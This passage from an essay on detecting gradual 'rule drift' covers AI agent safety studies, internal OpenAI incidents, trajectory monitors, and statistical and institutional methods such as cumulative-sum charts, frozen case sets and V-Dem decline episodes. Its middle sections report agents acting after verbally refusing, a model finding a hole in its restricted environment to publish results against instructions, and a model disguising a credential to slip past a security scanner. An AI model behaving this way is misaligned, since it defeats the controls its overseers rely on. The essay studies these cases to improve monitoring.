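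Most of the decline therefore happened within six replies. Every conversation included a determined adversary, so the results don't show the effect of length alone. They also depend on a single classifier.

Other studies use the word "drift" for failures that may not be gradual. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios and judged 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average. The rate exceeded 60% in the categories "long-horizon instability" and "objective drift". However, episodes in the main test lasted at most four turns, so the results are better evidence that agents give way to pressure than that they change slowly. Explicit warnings about the limits of the agent's authority reduced unsafe behaviour in most areas.

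In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) use "safety drift" to describe an agent that refuses in words and then acts anyway. When they asked seven older models to delete a patient's record for fun, four stated the rule correctly and refused, but still took steps towards deleting the record. Two others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused and did nothing. The study was a pilot with only one such request.

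### Incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then submitted its results publicly.

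In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised an access credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI presents this as a sequence of steps that can each look acceptable. But the model told the user it was avoiding the scanner, so a reviewer could have caught it from that comment alone. This case resembles the pupil climbing the school fence more than a gradual change in a rule. The contest case is harder to classify, because the model had conflicting instructions and OpenAI doesn't say whether it had lost track of the user's instructions.

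OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and the user then decides whether to continue. OpenAI says monitoring has to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

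When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity but did not publish a detection rate. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could run.

### When to interrupt

A monitor that waits until the end of a run can't prevent harm, but one that interrupts too early stops legitimate work. *StepSafe* (2026) gives the example of an agent preparing an authorised report that uses personal data. If a monitor stops the run as soon as the agent reads the data, the user never gets the report. *PASTABench* (2026) uses 1,139 trajectories to test whether a monitor interrupts the right runs, picks the right moment and identifies the danger.

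Even a complete trace is hard to classify as safe or unsafe. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the most advanced models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% at this task. F1 combines the share of unsafe traces that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most monitors read the agent's messages and actions, but *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) calculates a risk score from the model's internal states.

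False alarms also matter more when violations are rare. More than half of the test traces in the SafetyDrift study contained a violation. If only 10 of every 1,000 tasks contained one, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 117 false alarms, so a user would have to reject roughly twelve alarms for every real one.

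## Methods for detecting change that no single decision reveals

A trajectory monitor checks for a breach within one agent's task, but rule drift usually takes months or years and involves many people. Detecting it requires a record of the rule's starting point, which can be a number, a set of decided cases or the original text.

### Adding up small deviations

When a rule leaves a trail of numbers, the simplest tool comes from factory inspection. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954. Suppose a company records what share of requests for exceptions to a safety rule its managers approve each month. Let x(t) be the result in month t, measured in standard deviations above the starting level. One standard deviation is the typical size of the ordinary variation between months. The company then keeps a running total:

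S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

S starts at 0, and the company investigates when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k every month stops ordinary variation from building up. S never falls below 0, so a run of strict months doesn't offset later loose ones. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose approvals rise by 0.1 standard deviations every month, with no noise. For the first five months, x is no larger than k, so S stays at zero.

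| Month | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds in month 15. The traditional method, which sounds an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from the starting level, takes until month 31 here. It also compares results with a fixed reference, but it uses only the latest month's result. Comparing each month with the previous one never triggers an alarm unless the threshold is set to a difference of 0.1, which ordinary variation would exceed almost every month.

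Noise in real data narrows the gap between the first two methods. One unusually high month can cross the three-standard-deviation limit while the average is still well below it. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of this happening by month 19 is slightly better than even. The cumulative sum also tends to trigger an alarm earlier than it would without noise, but only by a few months.

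According to *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016), Page proposed judging a chart by its average wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed and its average wait for a true alarm after a change. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives these averages for a level that shifts suddenly and then stays at its new value.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average wait with a three-standard-deviation limit | Average wait with a cumulative sum |
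|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The last column assumes two running totals, one for loosening and one for tightening. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives a formula that adds their false-alarm rates, so a company that watches only for loosening would wait an average of about 930 months between false alarms. Individual waits vary widely. SigmaXL, another software maker, gives a median wait of 255 periods for a chart with an average wait of 370. A company that charted 100 rules in both directions every month would have to investigate a false alarm about every five months.

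Engineers can make the three-standard-deviation limit more sensitive by adding rules that flag runs of results on one side of the average. But one well-known set of such rules produces a false alarm about once every 95 points, as *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) notes.

Strong evidence shows that cumulative sums detect small, lasting changes, though most of it comes from industry. Using escalator maintenance data, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) tested a version that adjusts to the size of the change. This version would have raised an alarm by the 16th observation, even at a setting that allows only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A chart that evaluated each observation separately raised no alarm, even at a setting that allows one false alarm in 50.

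Rules are harder to chart than escalators because there are fewer readings to plot. A regulator that takes one reading a year would wait 15 years for the alarm in the worked example, and the Federal Reserve Board changed its bank limit too few times for any such chart. The company also needs an accurate starting level. If it sets that level a quarter of a standard deviation too low, it will get a false alarm every 139 months, as the second row of the table shows.

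The chart also has to track the right quantity. A chart of how deeply the shuttle's O-rings burnt might not have raised an alarm while managers accepted more and more damage, and a chart of official car emissions would have missed the gap between official and real-world emissions that on-board fuel meters now reveal. After an alarm, a company can safely reset the running total, S, to zero, but it should not change the starting level.

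### Deciding the same cases again

Most safety rules lead to verdicts rather than measurements. A frozen case set makes those verdicts countable by having people or models decide the same test cases again at intervals, without seeing the earlier answers.

A company can check whether its reading of a rule has shifted by having reviewers judge the same cases a year apart. It first writes down the rule and its purpose, then collects cases on which informed people hesitate, because small changes in a standard show up there first. A panel judges these cases, and the company records the verdicts and reasons but keeps them from later reviewers. A year later, it asks for new verdicts on the same facts. It should mix the old cases with live ones, because reviewers who know they are being tested may take unusual care.

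Suppose a rule lets an AI agent read customers' records "only when necessary", and the set contains 200 requests for access. The first panel allows 80 of them (40%), and the panel a year later allows 100 (50%). The later panel allows 30 requests that the first refused and refuses 10 that the first allowed.

If the reviewers were merely inconsistent, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. Forty coin tosses split 30 to 10, or more unevenly, only about once in 450 attempts, so inconsistency is a poor explanation. The estimated change is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16.

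A set of 40 requests with the same proportions would have been too small to distinguish a real change from chance. Six verdicts would have moved one way and two the other, and eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. Reusing the same requests also makes the estimate more precise. With a fresh sample of 200 each year, the interval would run from about 0 to 20 points.

The company should compare every panel with the first one, because a rise of two points from one year to the next is too small to detect with a set of this size. The second panel may also contain more lenient people, so the company can have two panels decide the set in the same month to measure how much panels differ when the interpretation of the rule has not changed. The work is considerable, since three reviewers who each spend five minutes on a case need 50 hours for one round.

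A language model can decide 200 cases in minutes, each in a new conversation. But models differ in how they interpret a rule, so a company that replaces its model has to run both the old and the new one on all the cases. It can do that only if the old model is still available.

A case set can fail if its cases leak into a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce the recorded verdicts while its treatment of new cases changes. A company can check for this by keeping some cases secret and by writing variants with different names and details. A model that matches the old verdicts on the originals but not on the variants has probably memorized the original verdicts.

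The set also becomes outdated, since cases written for chat programs in 2023 would not cover an agent that can delete files. The company can add new cases, but if it replaces a fifth of the set every year, none of the original cases will remain after five years, leaving no fixed reference. It is better to keep a core of the original cases and report their results separately.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their standards have stayed the same, because people who work together can change their standards together. Two reviewers may agree on 95% of cases and both be far more lenient than they were three years earlier. Only a comparison with the first panel's recorded verdicts can reveal that change. Those verdicts may have been mistaken, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof that the later panel is wrong.

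Wang and colleagues came close to demonstrating the method on AI systems when they repeated the same tests after every round of self-training. The experiments with coloured dots suggest that human reviewers need a similar check. None of these experiments addressed the harder question of whether an organisation would keep deciding the same cases for ten years and act on an unwelcome result.

### How V-Dem dates a democratic decline

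Political scientists face a similar problem when a democracy weakens through many small changes. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries every year on an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. Its dataset of "episodes" uses two thresholds to define when a run of small falls counts as a decline.

In the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), a possible episode starts in a year when the score falls by at least 0.01, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. It ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.

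The small threshold marks the start of a decline, and the large one excludes countries whose scores only fluctuate slightly. Suppose a country scores 0.80 and then loses 0.02 every year. No single fall looks serious, but the total reaches 0.10 in year 5, and the dataset then records a decline that began in year 1.

The start date is therefore known only in hindsight. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues date the start of Turkey's decline to 2007 and record a breakdown of democracy in 2014. An observer in 2007 would have seen one small fall and could not have known whether others would follow.

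Maerz and colleagues found 84 declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019 whose outcome was known, and 65 of them (77%) ended in breakdown. This figure excludes small declines that went no further, so it is not the chance of collapse once a decline begins. A fall of 0.01 in a democracy's score would not qualify alone, but if a coup cuts the score by another 0.30 the next year, both years count as one episode. Since 1946, the period for which they plotted coups, more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, so some of these declines ended abruptly.

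The thresholds can also miss a slow, steady decline. A country could lose 0.009 a year for 20 years, or 0.18 in total, without ever starting an episode, because the first threshold compares each year only with the year before. V-Dem's software lets researchers change every setting, including this threshold, but with a lower threshold, more episodes would start because of noise. Maerz and colleagues chose the default values by checking the results against the histories of real countries, so those histories can't provide an independent test. The Turkish example does show that the defaults produce a sensible account.

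V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgements, so if experts everywhere became gloomier about democracy, scores could fall with no change in how countries were governed. One precaution, similar to a frozen case set, is to have experts rate short descriptions of invented countries, which helps V-Dem compare how strictly they use the scale. V-Dem updates the episodes every year, and the edition in Our World in Data (2026) runs to 2025.

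### Harmful combinations

An index can show a decline without showing which rules caused it, so reviewers often go through a checklist of rules instead. Kim Lane Scheppele's *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) argues against relying on such checklists. A "Frankenstate" is a government assembled from parts that each exist in some respectable democracy but are dangerous together.

The main example in *Rights into Structures* (Scheppele, 2025) is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose parliament adopted the German requirement that two-thirds of legislators approve each constitutional judge. In Germany this forces parties to compromise, because the election system gives them seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Hungary's election law had given Orbán's party two-thirds of the seats in 2010, so the same requirement let it choose every judge without other parties' support. A reviewer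 who checked the appointment rule against a checklist, without considering the election law, would have judged it a model rule.

Scheppele gives another example in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*. German law let the population of an electoral district differ from the average by up to 25%, although the Council of Europe's Venice Commission recommends no more than 10%. The effect in Germany was small because seats awarded from party lists restored the balance. Hungary allowed the same 25% but combined it with an Italian practice that gave the winning party an advantage in the allocation of list seats.

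According to Scheppele, Orbán's government chose these combinations deliberately, whereas rule drift may be unplanned. Her argument still applies, because small changes can interact even if nobody intends them to. The DePuy hip, for example, combined features that the company had justified separately. A list of changed commitments in an AI company's safety framework can miss such interactions if it covers each commitment separately.

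Checking every combination of provisions soon becomes impractical, since 20 provisions form 190 pairs. Running scenarios through the whole system of rules takes less work. A reviewer of Hungary's rules could have asked how many judges a party with slightly more than half the popular vote could appoint without any opposition votes. A company could ask whether its current rules, taken together, would let one manager release a model that had failed a safety test. If the company reruns the same scenarios after every revision, they become another frozen case set.

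Scenarios reveal only the combinations someone thought to try. Judging a system as a whole also gives reviewers more discretion than a checklist, so critics can accuse them of double standards. Orbán's government made that complaint when outsiders objected to its German rule. Scheppele's examples show convincingly that checklists can miss a serious danger, but a few well-chosen cases can't show how often they do.

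### Making exceptions expire

Another approach, which does not measure drift, is to let an exception or a looser reading lapse on a fixed date unless someone justifies it again from the beginning. The person who wants to keep it then has to make the case, rather than its opponents having to notice it and object.

Letting exceptions expire is usually safer than letting the safety rule itself expire, because if people neglect to renew an exception, the original rule applies again and the protection isn't lost. The drawback is that a useful adaptation can also disappear because everyone was too busy to renew it.

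Expiry dates fail to limit exceptions when renewal becomes routine. Mulloy's launch waivers and the secret court's phone-record orders each lasted only a short time, but the people renewing them could rely on the last approval. Anyone seeking a renewal should have to justify the exception as if it were new. All the exceptions to one rule should also come up for renewal together. If a school renews 40 pupils' lunchtime passes one at a time, nobody has to justify letting all 40 out. The FDA similarly asks device makers to assess the cumulative effect of their small changes.

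The history of section 215 offers some evidence that expiry dates work better when legislators know how a provision is being used. Congress had given the provision an expiry date, so it had to vote on renewal in 2010 and 2011, but many members did not then know about the bulk collection. Expiry led to a real review only at the next deadline, 1 June 2015, when the programme was public.

### Readers who start from the original text

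People who have worked under a rule for years know why each exception seemed reasonable, which makes it hard for them to see the total change. An outsider can start with the original text and its stated purpose, then look at what the organisation does now. It is sensible for her to say whether the text permits the current practice before she reads the decisions made in between and the reasons for them. If she read those first, the same small steps that persuaded everyone else could persuade her too.

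Comparing the first and latest versions of a rule reveals only changes in its wording. To detect changes in how the rule is interpreted, an outside reviewer also needs records of actual decisions, though an organisation may be reluctant to show her confidential ones. She also needs time to understand the technical reasons for a change.

Outsiders don't always agree. In the phone-records case, the trial judge accepted the government's reading and the Second Circuit's judges later rejected it, though all of them came from outside the surveillance court. An outsider who starts from the original text can also be too strict, as most lawyers would now say Judge Bartlett was in the Buick case.

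An outside reviewer who returns every year gradually becomes an insider and may start comparing this year's practice with last year's. Replacing reviewers every few years prevents this but loses their experience. Outside reviewers may also lack the power to change anything, as the Institute of Medicine found when it advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) process. The independent technical authority that the Columbia investigators proposed for NASA would have had that power, at least over waivers.

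### Judging the change that was found

These methods can all show that practice has changed, but not whether the change was justified. The first step in judging the change is to state the total in one sentence, without mentioning the reinterpretations that led to it. For the 200 requests, that sentence might be "a year ago we refused 60% of these requests, and now we refuse 50%."

The next step is to examine the verdicts that changed, because the average change of 10 points doesn't distinguish adaptation from erosion. Suppose that 18 of the 30 newly allowed requests would have the agent read records from which a new tool had removed all personal details, and that independent testers had tried and failed to identify anyone from them. The rule exists to protect customers' privacy, so this is new evidence about the danger, and those 18 verdicts are adaptation. In the other 12, the managers'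 only new reason was that a project was late. That is evidence of pressure but has no bearing on privacy, so those verdicts look like erosion.

A count also gives every case equal weight. If one newly allowed request would expose the medical history of a million people, it matters more than the other 29 together, even though no statistical test could detect a change in one verdict. Reviewers should therefore read the most dangerous cases individually, whatever the total is.

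When the evidence about a rule's purpose is missing or disputed, the company can ask the people the rule protects. It could describe the old and new practices to a group of customers, without saying which is current, and ask which they would accept. This comes close to the first section's test, because the customers judge the whole change at once and can't favour a practice merely because it already exists. But they may lack technical knowledge, and a small panel may not represent everyone affected. If neither new evidence nor the customers' answers support the looser practice, the company should return to the original until someone can make a better case.

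The company in the example might openly amend its rule to permit the 18 requests and go back to refusing the other 12. It should then keep the first panel's verdicts and record the new ones next to them, so that the next comparison still measures the total change since the start.
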